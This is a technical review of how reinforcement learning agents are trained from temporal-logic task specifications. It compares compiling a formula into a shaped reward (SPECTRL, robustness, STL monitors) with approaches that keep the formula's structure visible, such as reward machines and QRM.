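# Training Agents on Logical Task Specifications: Compiling the Formula into a Shaped Reward or Learning Directly from It

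## Tasks written as formulas, and two ways to train on them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trying actions and receiving feedback on the results. The feedback is usually a number, called the reward, and someone has to write the function that produces it. For more than a decade, some researchers have instead written the task as a formula in temporal logic, which computer scientists first used to state how a system must behave over time. Each of the agent's attempts either satisfies the formula or doesn't, and the agent should learn to satisfy it as often as possible.

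There are two main ways to train an agent on such a formula. One automatically compiles the formula into a reward function and trains the agent on it with a standard learning algorithm. The other builds the learning algorithm, or the agent's decision rule, around the formula. The learner receives numbers in both cases, but only in the second does the algorithm also have access to the formula.

### The environment, the policy and the reward

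The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a distribution over initial states, and a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies depend only on the current state, while more general ones can depend on the whole history. Following a policy in an MDP produces a run, a sequence of states and actions. Because transitions are random, the same policy can produce many different runs.

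The agent knows S and A but not the transition probabilities T. It can learn about T only by calling a simulator, which may be a program or the physical robot itself. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator by two operations: reset() puts the environment back in its initial state, and step(a) performs action a and returns a next state drawn according to T.

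A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each state and action. Over an endless run the usual objective is the expected discounted sum

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. If the run has a fixed length H, the agent can simply maximise the expected total of H rewards.

*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), illustrates the sum with a four-state example. The agent starts in s₀, and its task is to reach s₁. Action a₁ takes it to s₁ or to a trap, s₃, with equal probability. Action a₂ takes it to a waiting state, s₂, from which it moves to s₁ with a small probability ε at each step. Suppose each step in s₁ earns a reward of 1. The policy that picks a₁ then collects γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ) half the time and nothing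 otherwise, so J = γ/(2(1 − γ)), which is 4.5 for γ = 0.9.

### What goes wrong with hand-written rewards

The reward is obvious in that example, but not for a robot that moves boxes around a warehouse. The designer has to decide whether to reward each box or only a series of them, and how large the penalty for a collision should be relative to that reward. A robot rewarded mainly for avoiding obstacles may never move, and one rewarded too much for deliveries may take dangerous shortcuts. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, the *Communications of the ACM* article that shares the tutorial's title, uses this case to illustrate the complaint that motivates the subject, that reward engineering mixes up two problems. Task specification means stating what the agent should accomplish, and reward shaping means finding the feedback that best helps it learn to do so. A hand-written reward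 has to solve both with the same numbers, so a designer who raises a bonus to speed up learning may unintentionally change which behaviour is best.

*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) describes further practical difficulties. The designer often has to add variables to the state to record which subtasks the agent has finished. The choice among reward functions that encode the same task can greatly affect whether the algorithm converges. And if the designer rewards subgoals along the way, something must stop the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly.

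A logical specification solves only the first problem. The task "reach the target g and never touch an obstacle o" becomes Eventually g ∧ Always ¬o, with no weights to balance. The second problem remains because the agent still needs feedback it can learn from, but the designer no longer has to solve it while stating the task.

### Linear temporal logic

The best-known language for such specifications is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977. Its formulas start from atomic propositions, which are plain facts such as "the robot is in region C". A labelling function L lists the propositions that are true in each state, and so turns a run into a sequence of labels. The grammar is short:

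φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | Next φ | φ Until φ

Next φ holds if φ holds at the following step. Under the standard definition, given in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026), φ₁ Until φ₂ holds if φ₂ holds at some step k and φ₁ holds at every step before k. The other two common operators are defined using Until. Eventually φ is short for true Until φ, and Always φ is short for ¬Eventually ¬φ (φ never fails).

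Several textbook control problems can be written as short formulas. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write balancing a pole on a moving cart as Always up, and driving a car to the top of a hill as Eventually goal. For a pendulum that starts out hanging and has to swing up and stay there, they write Eventually Always up. The pendulum may fall any number of times at first, as long as it stays up from some moment on.

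A run either satisfies a formula or does not, so the natural measure of a policy is its satisfaction probability, the chance that a run it produces makes the formula true. Learning from a specification φ means finding a policy π that maximises

J^φ(π) = Pr[ a run of π satisfies φ ].

In the four-state example with φ = Eventually s₁, the policy that picks a₁ has satisfaction probability 0.5. The policy that picks a₂ has satisfaction probability 1 for any ε > 0, because an agent that keeps waiting in s₂ will almost surely reach s₁. Unlike the discounted sum, satisfaction probability does not penalize waiting.

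Anyone can also check a finished policy against the formula, whatever method produced the policy. Formulas carry over from one environment to another as well. Bansal points out in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (an earlier overview with the same title) that a reward function makes sense only for the states and actions over which its designer defined it, whereas a formula refers only to propositions and applies wherever a labelling function supplies them. This assumes that somebody can supply a labelling function. It is easy to tell whether "in region C" is true for a robot with a map and exact coordinates, but much harder for one with only a camera.

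### SPECTRL and the warehouse robot

LTL can express more than most robot tasks need. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani designed a smaller language, SPECTRL, around the observation that users usually have a sequence of high-level steps in mind. It has four constructs, here with the keywords of the 2025 tutorial (the original has "achieve" for Eventually):

φ ::= Eventually b | φ Ensuring b | φ₁ ; φ₂ | φ₁ or φ₂

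The letter b stands for a predicate, a condition that is true or false of a single state. For a finite run with states s₀, …, sₜ the constructs have these meanings:

- Eventually b is true if at least one of the states satisfies b.
- φ Ensuring b is true if the run satisfies φ and every one of its states satisfies b.
- φ₁ ; φ₂ is true if the run splits into two parts, s₀ … sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁ … sₜ, such that the first satisfies φ₁ and the second satisfies φ₂.
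- φ₁ or φ₂ is true if the run satisfies at least one of the two.

An infinite run satisfies φ if some finite prefix does. The safety constraint in (Eventually g) Ensuring ¬o therefore requires the robot to avoid obstacles only until it has reached g, which in LTL would be ¬o Until (g ∧ ¬o). The formula Eventually g ∧ Always ¬o is stricter, because a collision a thousand steps after the robot reaches g still makes it false.

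The running example is a warehouse of interconnected rooms. The state is the robot's position (x, y), an action is a velocity, and the robot starts at a random point of a region A. It must first visit either region X or region E, then go to region C, and avoid the obstacles O throughout:

((Eventually X or Eventually E) ; Eventually C) Ensuring ¬O

A run from A to X to C that avoids O satisfies the formula. A run that goes straight to C does not satisfy it until the robot visits X or E and then returns to C. A run that hits an obstacle between X and C can never satisfy it.

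The building has no direct path from E to C, so X is the better first stop. The robot does not know this and cannot learn it from the formula, which allows either X or E because it describes the task and not the walls. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) uses the same problem in a grid of nine rooms, with different names for the regions. This small problem combines a choice, an order and a constraint with a fact the robot can learn only by exploring.

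### Tasks that depend on history

Suppose an agent must go to a place t and then return to its starting place s. In SPECTRL, this task is Eventually t ; Eventually s. No reward of the form r(state, action) expresses it. At a point m halfway between s and t, the agent should move towards t on the way out and towards s on the way back, but such a reward gives any particular move at m the same value on both legs.

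No choice of numbers avoids this problem. A discounted reward of this form always has an optimal policy that looks only at the current state and always picks the same action there. Such a policy makes the same move at m every time, so it either never reaches t or never gets back from it, and it fails the errand completely. Yang and colleagues make the general point that the best policy for an LTL formula, unlike the best policy for a discounted reward, may need to remember the past.

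The repair is to put the missing memory into the state. An automaton is a finite-state machine that reads the labels of a run one at a time and keeps track of how much of the task is done. For the errand it needs three states: q₀ (t not yet visited), q₁ (t visited, now heading back) and q₂ (done). It moves from q₀ to q₁ when the label "at t" appears, and from q₁ to q₂ when "at s" appears. The product MDP combines the two machines. Its states are pairs (s, q), and its transition probabilities are

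P((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = T(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise,

where δ is the automaton's transition rule. The environment moves at random as before, and the automaton follows along according to the label of the new state. A reward of 1 for entering q₂ is now an ordinary reward, since the pair (m, q₀) and the pair (m, q₁) are different states and can call for different actions. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, put it compactly: such rewards are not Markovian over the environment's states, but they are over the pairs.

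Four automaton states are enough for the warehouse formula. They record whether the robot has visited neither X nor E, visited one of them, gone on to C, or hit an obstacle before finishing. The states do not need to distinguish a visit to X from a visit to E, because the rest of the task is the same after either. Only the position half of the pair shows that the robot is in E, with no direct way to C.

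This construction suits reinforcement learning because it requires no knowledge of T. To simulate one step of the product, the program calls step(a) on the original simulator, reads the label of the returned state, and advances the automaton. It never has to build the full table of pairs, which could be enormous. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) updates the automaton state from the observed labels as the agent moves, and Hau and Abate likewise compute product states only when they need them. The trained policy takes both s and q as input, so in the original environment it is a policy with a small memory that holds the current automaton state.

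A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, which limits what it can track. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that it cannot handle a task that depends on counting how often something has happened, with no upper bound. Memory can also come from other sources. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) presents a method that learns LTL tasks without access to the automaton and outperforms baselines that have it. The method also learns the pattern "some number of a's, then exactly as many b's", which no finite automaton can recognise.

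### Endless tasks and finite horizons

Unlike the errand and the warehouse task, "keep visiting X and E forever" never ends, so no automaton state can mean "done" for it. Büchi acceptance handles such tasks by marking some automaton states as accepting and counting an infinite run as a success if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. For the patrol, the automaton could enter an accepting state each time the robot completes another round of both regions. Recent work mostly uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which follow fixed rules except for a few special jumps that the agent chooses as extra actions. An algorithm can build one for any LTL formula. Hau and Abate prefer them to the older deterministic Rabin automata because those can be doubly exponential in size and have a more complicated acceptance condition. The product works as before, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient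 Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) includes a theorem to this effect for its own version, which adds a counter. By that theorem, a memoryless policy that maximises the chance of meeting the Büchi condition in this product becomes a finite-memory policy that is optimal for the LTL formula in the original MDP.

Specifications also differ in how long one has to watch a run to know whether it succeeded. A specification is finitary if there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of any run determine whether it succeeded. "a is true now and at the next step" is finitary, with H = 2. "Eventually g" is not finitary, because a run that has not reached g after a million steps may still do so. "Always ¬o" is not finitary either, because a finite stretch of a run can refute it but cannot confirm it. Adding a deadline makes both finitary, and a deadline is often realistic for a robot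 with a battery or a shift to finish. The warehouse task is a finite-horizon task if it has a limit of H steps and an infinite-horizon task otherwise. Much of what theorists have proved about learning from formulas, both positive and negative, depends on whether there is such a limit.

### The two strategies

Compiling the formula is the older and more common approach. Alur and colleagues describe the usual steps: translate the formula into an automaton, form its product with the MDP, attach rewards to the product's transitions so that a high total roughly corresponds to acceptance, and run an off-the-shelf algorithm such as Q-learning. The simplest compiled reward is 1 for a run that satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. An agent that explores at random may hardly ever receive the 1, so compilers usually add intermediate rewards, which the user doesn't have to write. These can come from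 quantitative semantics, which measure by how much a run satisfies or violates the formula.

This approach is appealing mostly for practical reasons. Algorithms for discounted rewards have convergence proofs and mature software, and when a better one appears, the user can switch to it without changing the specification. Users have less of this freedom with a method built around one specification language.

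The first argument for a specification-native algorithm is that compilation hides the task's structure from the learner. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a learning algorithm normally treats the reward function as a black box, even though somebody wrote its code and could have shown it to the agent. In the warehouse, an algorithm that receives only states and rewards has to learn from experience that the task has two stages and that the first offers a choice, although the formula contains both facts before training starts. Alur and colleagues similarly note that the learner can have the specification in advance but discovers local rewards only by exploring.

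Researchers have used that advance knowledge in several ways. A reward machine is an automaton that produces the rewards and exposes its states to the learning algorithm. DiRL, the algorithm from the 2021 nine-rooms paper, turns the formula into a graph of subtasks and plans a route through it while learning the subtasks. Other methods feed a representation of the formula into the policy, so that one policy can attempt many tasks. All of these methods still use rewards. DiRL, for example, constructs a separate reward function for each subtask and trains on it with a standard algorithm.

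The two strategies also overlap. Bansal sorts the algorithms into those that convert specifications to rewards and compositional ones, which split the task into parts and combine the policies learned for each. SPECTRL's compiler belongs to the first group, but the policy that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani train with it takes the automaton's state as input and has a separate neural network for each state, so it retains some of the formula's structure. The learning algorithm that adjusts those networks, however, only compares total rewards, whereas a specification-native algorithm can list X and E as alternatives and estimate the chance of reaching C from each.

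## The case for compiling the formula into a shaped reward

Jothimurugan and colleagues want programming a robot to be like programming in a high-level language, where a compiler produces the machine code. The user states the task, a compiler generates the reward, and the robot learns the movements through reinforcement learning. Users who know their robot well can adjust the compiler's default choices.

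The learning algorithm can be replaced in this scheme. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, call their compiler algorithm-agnostic because it requires only a labelling function. They train agents on its rewards with Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for states and actions, and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts a neural network in small steps. Other groups have used quite different algorithms to train on compiled rewards.

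### A reward of 1 for success

Suppose the task has a time limit of H steps. The simplest compiler pays 0 at every step before the last, and at step H it pays 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 if not. The expected total is then

1 · Pr[ run satisfies φ ] + 0 · Pr[ run violates φ ] = J^φ(π),

which is the satisfaction probability itself. Nothing gets lost in translation: the policy with the highest expected reward is the policy most likely to complete the task. The learner needs the automaton's state and the number of steps left as part of its own state, and the product construction supplies the first of these. In his 2023 thesis, Jothimurugan points out that this reward is also enough for a PAC guarantee, a promise that after a number of samples fixed in advance the policy is, with high probability, close to the best possible.

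He adds that such a reward is usually impractical for complex tasks. Suppose a warehouse robot moving at random reaches X or E in one run out of 50, and then gets to C in time in one out of 50 of those. It will get its first reward after about 2,500 runs on average. A third stage of the same difficulty would raise that to 125,000. Until then every run scores 0, whether the robot stopped one step short of C or circled in its starting corner, so the reward gives the learner no basis for ranking one run above the other.

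### Measuring how close a run came

Quantitative semantics, also called robustness, replaces true and false with a real number. The number is positive if the run satisfies the formula, and it grows with the margin. The user supplies a number for each basic predicate, usually a distance. Jothimurugan and colleagues use

- reach x: 1 − d(s, x)
- avoid O: d(s, O)

where d is the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances. "Reach x" is therefore true within 1 unit of x, and a robot 5 units away has the value −4. "And" takes the minimum of its parts, because a conjunction is only as secure as its weakest member, and "or" takes the maximum.

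The four SPECTRL constructs extend these values from single states to whole runs:

- Eventually b (achieve b in the original) has the largest value that b takes at any state of the run.
- φ Ensuring b has the minimum of φ's value and the smallest value that b takes at any state.
- φ₁ ; φ₂ considers every way of cutting the run in two. For each cut it takes the smaller of φ₁'s value on the first part and φ₂'s value on the second, and it keeps the best result over all cuts.
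- φ₁ or φ₂ has the larger of the two values.

In the warehouse, let each region be the box of points within 1 unit of its centre. A robot passes 0.4 units from the centre of X, never comes nearer than 5 units to E, later passes 0.7 units from the centre of C, and always keeps at least 0.2 units from the obstacles. Its run has the value

min( max(0.6, −4), 0.3, 0.2 ) = 0.2.

The run satisfies the formula, and it came closest to violating the obstacle-clearance requirement. The value would have been −2 if the robot had stopped 3 units from C, and −1 if it had stopped 2 units away. The 0-or-1 reward gives both failures the same score, while this one gives the closer stop a higher score.

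### Robustness used directly as the reward

The most direct compiler gives the agent this number as its reward at the end of the run. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) built one around a language they named truncated LTL, whose formulas apply to finite runs of any length. They rejected signal temporal logic (STL), an existing language with quantitative semantics, because it requires a time bound on every operator. A user who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge would have to specify how long opening the door may take, and a badly chosen bound could rule out a robot that can do the job.

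Li and colleagues first tested the robustness reward on a simulated three-joint arm. In the easier task, the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the harder one, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order without returning to any of them. They compared robustness with two hand-written rewards, one that gave fixed values for goals and collisions and one based on weighted distances, with the weights tuned by grid search. On the easier task, the distance reward did about as well as robustness. On the harder task, robustness did much better than both, and the arm learned nothing useful from the fixed rewards because it received them too rarely. However, Li and colleagues scored every policy by its robustness, which favours the policy trained on it.

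Their physical experiment doesn't have this problem. A Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread in a toaster without touching the toaster or the table, keeping its gripper closed until it reached the slot and open afterwards. Training took 80 rounds of ten attempts, with each attempt lasting about six seconds. The policy trained on robustness succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained on a hand-tuned distance reward never learned when to open the gripper.

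Li and colleagues credit the reward's nested minimums and maximums. At any moment only the worst part of the task determines the score, so the learner works on that part until another becomes the worst. The same property makes the reward sensitive to units. Baxter's gripper position runs from 0 to 100 and its distances are in metres, so the learner could spend all its effort on one part of the formula. Li and colleagues rescaled the values by hand to prevent this.

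Robustness also doesn't supply the memory that a task with several stages needs. The arm completed its three goals in order partly because Li and colleagues gave it different policy parameters for each time step, so the time step served as memory. A single network that takes only the current state as input has no such memory.

### How the SPECTRL compiler works

The SPECTRL compiler, which Jothimurugan and colleagues presented in 2019, keeps the quantitative semantics and adds the missing memory. One of their examples is a quadcopter that flies to a site p, takes a photograph and returns to its owner at h, without hitting a building O or running out of fuel:

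(Eventually reach p ; Eventually reach h) Ensuring (avoid O ∧ fuel > 0)

The compiler builds a task monitor from this formula, an automaton with real-valued variables called registers. The monitor for the quadcopter has four states. In m₁ the quadcopter has not yet reached p. In m₂ it has reached p, and the monitor checks that it has respected the constraints so far. In m₃ it is on its way home, and in m₄ it has arrived. Register x₁ stores the value of "reach p" when the monitor moves from m₁ to m₂, and x₂ stores the value of "reach h" on arrival at m₄. Registers x₃ and x₄ hold the running minimums of the distance to the building and the fuel. A run that ends in m₄ receives the reward min{x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄}.

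The compiler builds the monitor from the parts of the formula, much as a text-search program turns a regular expression into an automaton. Each Eventually becomes a two-state monitor. Ensuring adds a register that holds a running minimum, a sequence links the final states of one monitor to the start of the next, and a choice merges the starting states of two monitors. The resulting monitor has no cycles except self-loops, so it never returns to a state it has left.

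The final reward depends on when the monitor counts a subtask as done. The quadcopter may enter the box around p near its edge, where "reach p" has the value 0.1. If the monitor stores that value immediately, the final reward can't exceed 0.1, even though a few more steps towards the centre might raise the value to 0.9. The quantitative semantics chooses the best place to cut a run after it has finished. The policy has to choose during the run, so the compiler adds this choice to the policy's actions. At each step the policy picks both a velocity and one of the monitor transitions whose conditions hold.

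The learner thus works in a product MDP with states (s, m, v), where m is the monitor's state and v holds the register values. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a run satisfies the formula if and only if some sequence of monitor choices along that run yields a positive reward.

### The reward for unfinished runs

So far a run that never reaches a final monitor state earns −∞, which is as uninformative as the 0 of the simplest reward. The compiler therefore shapes the reward a second time. For a non-final monitor state m it defines

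α(s, m, v) = the largest value of the condition on any transition from m to a different monitor state.

In m₁ this is the value of "reach p", so α says how close the quadcopter came to finishing its current step. An unfinished run then earns

max α + 2·C_u·(d − D) + C_ℓ,

where the maximum covers the time since the run entered its last monitor state. The number d is the depth of that state, meaning the length of the longest path to it from the start, and D is the greatest depth in the monitor. The user supplies two bounds: C_u is at least as large as |α| can ever be, and C_ℓ lies below every reward that a finished run can earn. Finished runs keep the reward they had.

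Take C_u = 10, C_ℓ = −10 and D = 3, which is the greatest depth in the quadcopter's monitor. A run stuck at depth 0 whose best α was −4 scores −4 − 60 − 10 = −74. One stuck at depth 1 with a worse α of −6 scores −6 − 40 − 10 = −56, which is still higher. Since α must lie between −10 and 10, each depth has its own range of scores:

| Where the run ends | Shaped reward |
|---|---|
| Depth 0 | −80 to −60 |
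| Depth 1 | −60 to −40 |
| Depth 2 | −40 to −20 |
| Final state | above −10 |

The ranges touch but never overlap, so progress through the monitor always brings at least as much reward as any improvement within one state. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that if one run beats another under the unshaped reward, it also beats it under the shaped one, and that of two unfinished runs, the one that got deeper into the monitor never scores lower. The quadcopter also cannot collect the same bonus twice by flying back and forth, because the score depends on where the run ended and the monitor never moves backwards.

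The theorem is about how individual runs are ranked. In a deterministic environment, a policy produces a single run from each starting state, so the best policy remains the best under the shaped reward. In a random environment, a policy's score is an average over many runs, and a policy that satisfies the formula less often may have a higher average. For random environments, Jothimurugan and colleagues claim only that the shaping worked well in their experiments.

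The claim that any learning algorithm will work also needs a small qualification. This reward scores a whole run at once, and for an unfinished run it depends on the best α since the monitor last changed state, which the registers don't store. Policy-gradient methods and random search can use such a score as it is, but an algorithm that requires a reward for each step, computed from the current state, would need another register to store that value.

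### The 2019 experiments

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested the compiler on a simulated robot in a plane, with random noise in its movements, a limited supply of fuel and 40 steps per run. The robot started at (5, 0), and a square obstacle stood between it and the point (5, 10). There were seven tasks:

- reach (5, 10) while avoiding the obstacle
- the same without running out of fuel
- go to (5, 10) and come back
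- reach either of two points and then a third
- visit three, four or five points in order (three tasks).

The learning algorithm was augmented random search, which perturbs the policy's parameters at random and moves them in the directions that scored better. One baseline was truncated LTL with the same learning algorithm, and the other was the constrained cross-entropy method, which is designed for tasks with constraints. Both baselines used a single network that saw only the current state.

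SPECTRL came close to a 100% success rate in all five training runs on the first five tasks, and in four of the five runs on the two longest. The cross-entropy method did worse once the task included a fuel limit as well as the obstacle. Truncated LTL did about as well as SPECTRL on some of the shorter tasks, at least in some runs, but both baselines did poorly once there were three or more points to visit in order. In the three-point task, the robot has to leave (5, 0) upwards the first time and to the right the second time, so it can't choose its direction from its position alone. Truncated LTL could learn the there-and-back task, probably because the robot can pass the obstacle on one side going out and on the other coming home, so it never needs two different moves at the same place.

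These comparisons don't show how much the shaping contributed, because SPECTRL also differed from the baselines in its memory and its use of a separate network for each monitor state. Jothimurugan and colleagues isolated the shaping better by running SPECTRL with the same monitor but without partial credit for unfinished runs. The learner then made no progress unless it found, by chance, a policy that reached a final monitor state, and performance fell most on the tasks with the most stages.

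In another experiment, called cart-pole, a cart had to keep a pole upright while moving right and then back again. SPECTRL learned this fastest, truncated LTL learned it more slowly, and the cross-entropy method failed. All of these are small problems by current standards, and each learning curve averages only three training runs. For the navigation tasks, those three were left after dropping the best and worst of five. The results are good evidence that memory and partial credit matter for tasks with several stages, but weak evidence about how far the method scales.

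### Paying at every step

Adalat and Belardinelli object that both of these compilers delay the reward. Truncated LTL can't produce a reward until the run is complete, and SPECTRL's raw reward stays at −∞ until the monitor reaches its final state. They also doubt that using one network per monitor state will scale to large formulas. Their quantitative reward monitors give a reward at every step.

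The labels in their logic are numbers between 0 and 1. For cart-pole, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls linearly to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians. Negation turns a value v into 1 − v, and "and" is again the minimum. A register for Eventually p holds the largest value of p so far, and one for Always p holds the smallest. At each step the monitor updates its registers and gives the agent a reward equal to the current value of the whole formula multiplied by a weight. The number of monitor states and transitions grows only linearly with the length of the formula. If a run violates a pure safety formula, the monitor gives a fixed penalty from then on, whatever else the agent achieves.

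Adalat and Belardinelli compared these monitors with Boolean ones, which pay only when the formula is true, and with the hand-written rewards that came with 12 standard test environments. They measured task completion on a scale hidden from the agent and averaged it over the whole of training, so fast learning counts as well as the final result. Six of the environments show the range:

| Environment | Hand-written | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
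|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Island Navigation | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

The quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one in 11 of the 12 environments, by a wide margin in some and a fraction of a point in others. It lost to the hand-written rewards in nine, partly because those rewards sometimes use information the agent cannot observe, while Adalat and Belardinelli restricted their labels to what it can. So graded values usually work better than just giving a 1 for success, but an expert who tunes a reward for one environment can still do better.

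The gains were large in continuous control problems such as Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing itself up, but small in grid worlds. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that distance is a poor guide in grid worlds because it ignores obstacles. The same problem arises in the warehouse, where a robot in E may earn a good score for being close to C in a straight line, even though it can't go there directly.

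### Compilers for tasks with deadlines

Much recent work has returned to STL, the language with time bounds that Li and colleagues avoided. Deadlines make the memory problem harder, because the policy must track when something happened as well as whether it did. One remedy is to give the policy a record of past states, but this record becomes very large for long tasks.

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) compiles the formula into an automaton with clocks instead. The policy sees a short list of active obligations, such as "return to the centre within 30 steps", and the time elapsed on each. At each step it earns a reward proportional to how much of the automaton is in accepting states. A policy that reaches the maximum total of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. Bozkurt and colleagues avoid maximising expected robustness because a policy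 could score well by satisfying the formula by a wide margin in a few runs and failing in most.

Bozkurt and colleagues trained unmodified PPO in five simulated environments, from cart-pole to a robotic hand. The baselines used robustness as the reward and either received the last 5, 50 or 500 observations or used a recurrent network that could form its own memory. On a task without deadlines, the compiled reward soon led to a 100% success rate, and the baselines were competitive in only one environment. With a 30-step deadline added, the baselines fell much further behind. A version of the compiled reward without graded values succeeded almost as often, though usually with smaller margins, so the explicit memory seems to matter more for success in these tasks than the grading. The memory's main limit is capacity, because a formula that creates many simultaneous obligations can overflow the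 list.

Another way to avoid storing history is to settle the timetable before training. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, start from a tube, a region of space that moves over time such that any run staying inside it satisfies the formula. If the tube at time t is a ball with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward is

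k · ( r(t) − ‖x − c(t)‖ ),

which is positive inside the ball and highest at its centre. The policy needs only the current state and the time, and a standard algorithm can do the rest. But staying in the tube is just one way to satisfy the formula. A ball-shaped tube for the warehouse would have to pass through X or through E, so someone would have to make that choice before the robot had discovered that E has no direct route to C.

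*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) searches for the best time to reach each subgoal during training instead of fixing the times in advance. If the robot must visit A and B within 160 steps, the method proposes a time for each visit, perhaps 35 and 120, and rewards the policy for approaching whichever comes next. It then uses the learner's value estimates to look for better times. Across five environments, its success rate was on average 31.6% higher than that of the best baseline. TGPO trains the policy with PPO, but its search over times works directly on the formula's parts, which brings it closer to the specification-native approach. It does not yet handle tasks that must recur indefinitely or formulas that contain "or".

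### What the user still has to set

The user still has to do some of the work of balancing goals against penalties that compilation was meant to remove, because the compiler has settings of its own. Li and colleagues had to rescale the gripper's values. Adalat and Belardinelli give the cart's position a weight of 2 and the pole's balance a weight of 4, and the reward in TGPO has four coefficients, for distance, progress, success and violations. SPECTRL needs no such weights, but it needs the two bounds and a sensible distance for each predicate. The user is still better off than before, because the formula remains a fixed standard for testing the policy when a setting turns out badly.

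A shaped reward can be used with any learner, but an off-the-shelf algorithm does not use the formula's structure to plan or to divide up the task. Jothimurugan acknowledges in his thesis that this is also true of SPECTRL and gives it as the reason for developing DiRL.

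## The case for a reward that keeps the formula's structure visible

Toro Icarte, Klassen, Valenzano and McIlraith (2018) took a position between the two strategies by compiling the task into a reward machine that keeps the task's structure visible to the learner. Their paper, *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced reward machines and the first algorithm that uses them.

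### From a task to a reward machine

A simple reward machine has five parts:

- U, a finite set of states
- u₀, the initial state
- F, a set of terminal states, which end the run
- δᵤ(u, σ), the next machine state after state u and label σ
- δᵣ(u, σ), the reward for that step.

In the general version, each machine state supplies a reward function r(s, a, s′) instead of a number, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force a robot applies to its joints. Two papers from November 2026, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* and *RM-VLM*, use nearly the same definition, with one accepting and one rejecting state.

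Suppose the warehouse robot starts in A and has to visit X, return to A and then visit E, without hitting an obstacle O. The machine needs three working states:

| Machine state | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (X not yet visited) | X | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ (heading back to A) | A | u₂ | 0 |
| u₂ (heading for E) | E | done | 1 |
| any of the three | O | failed | 0 |

Any other label leaves the machine in its current state and gives a reward of 0. If the third transition led back to u₀ instead of to "done", the task would be an endless patrol.

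The simplest way to use the machine is to run a standard algorithm on the product MDP, where the machine serves only as memory. This is the main baseline in the group's experiments.

### Learning for every machine state at once

Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), the algorithm from 2018, keeps a separate table q_u of estimated future rewards for each machine state u and updates all the tables after every step. Suppose action a takes the robot from s to s′ and produces the label σ. For each machine state u, the algorithm

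1. looks up the next machine state u′ = δᵤ(u, σ) and the reward r = δᵣ(u, σ) that would have followed if the machine had been in u
2. moves q_u(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ · max q_u′(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next action a′. If u′ is terminal, the target is just r.

Suppose the robot is still looking for X and enters E. With standard Q-learning, it learns only that this move did not help it find X. QRM also updates the table for u₂, where the same move would have finished the task and earned 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, that entry rises from 0 to 0.5. Whenever the robot returns to A, QRM can also improve the table for u₁. By the time the robot first reaches X, it may already have learned how to get back to A and then to E.

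The saving can be large. At the earlier odds of one in 50 per leg, a robot moving at random would complete all three legs in one run out of 125,000. But every run starts in A, where the third leg also starts, so about one run in 50 reaches E, and the first to do so gives the u₂ table its first reward.

Toro Icarte and colleagues later recast this idea as counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each real step, CRM generates one artificial experience per machine state and gives them all to the learning algorithm. With tables, CRM and QRM make identical updates. With neural networks, QRM trains a separate network for each machine state, while CRM trains one network that takes the machine state u as an input. The two did about equally well in the one environment where the group compared them. CRM needed a much wider network there, but it is far easier to add to existing code.

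When Q-values are stored in a table, both methods converge to a policy with the highest discounted reward, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof relies on each artificial record having the same distribution as a real one. This is true because the environment's transition probabilities don't depend on the machine state and the machine is deterministic. The guarantee doesn't hold with neural networks, just as it doesn't in ordinary Q-learning.

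The drawback is that the learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from experience its current policy did not produce. Q-learning and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a neural-network method for continuous actions, meet this requirement. It excludes PPO, which several compilers use.

### One option per transition

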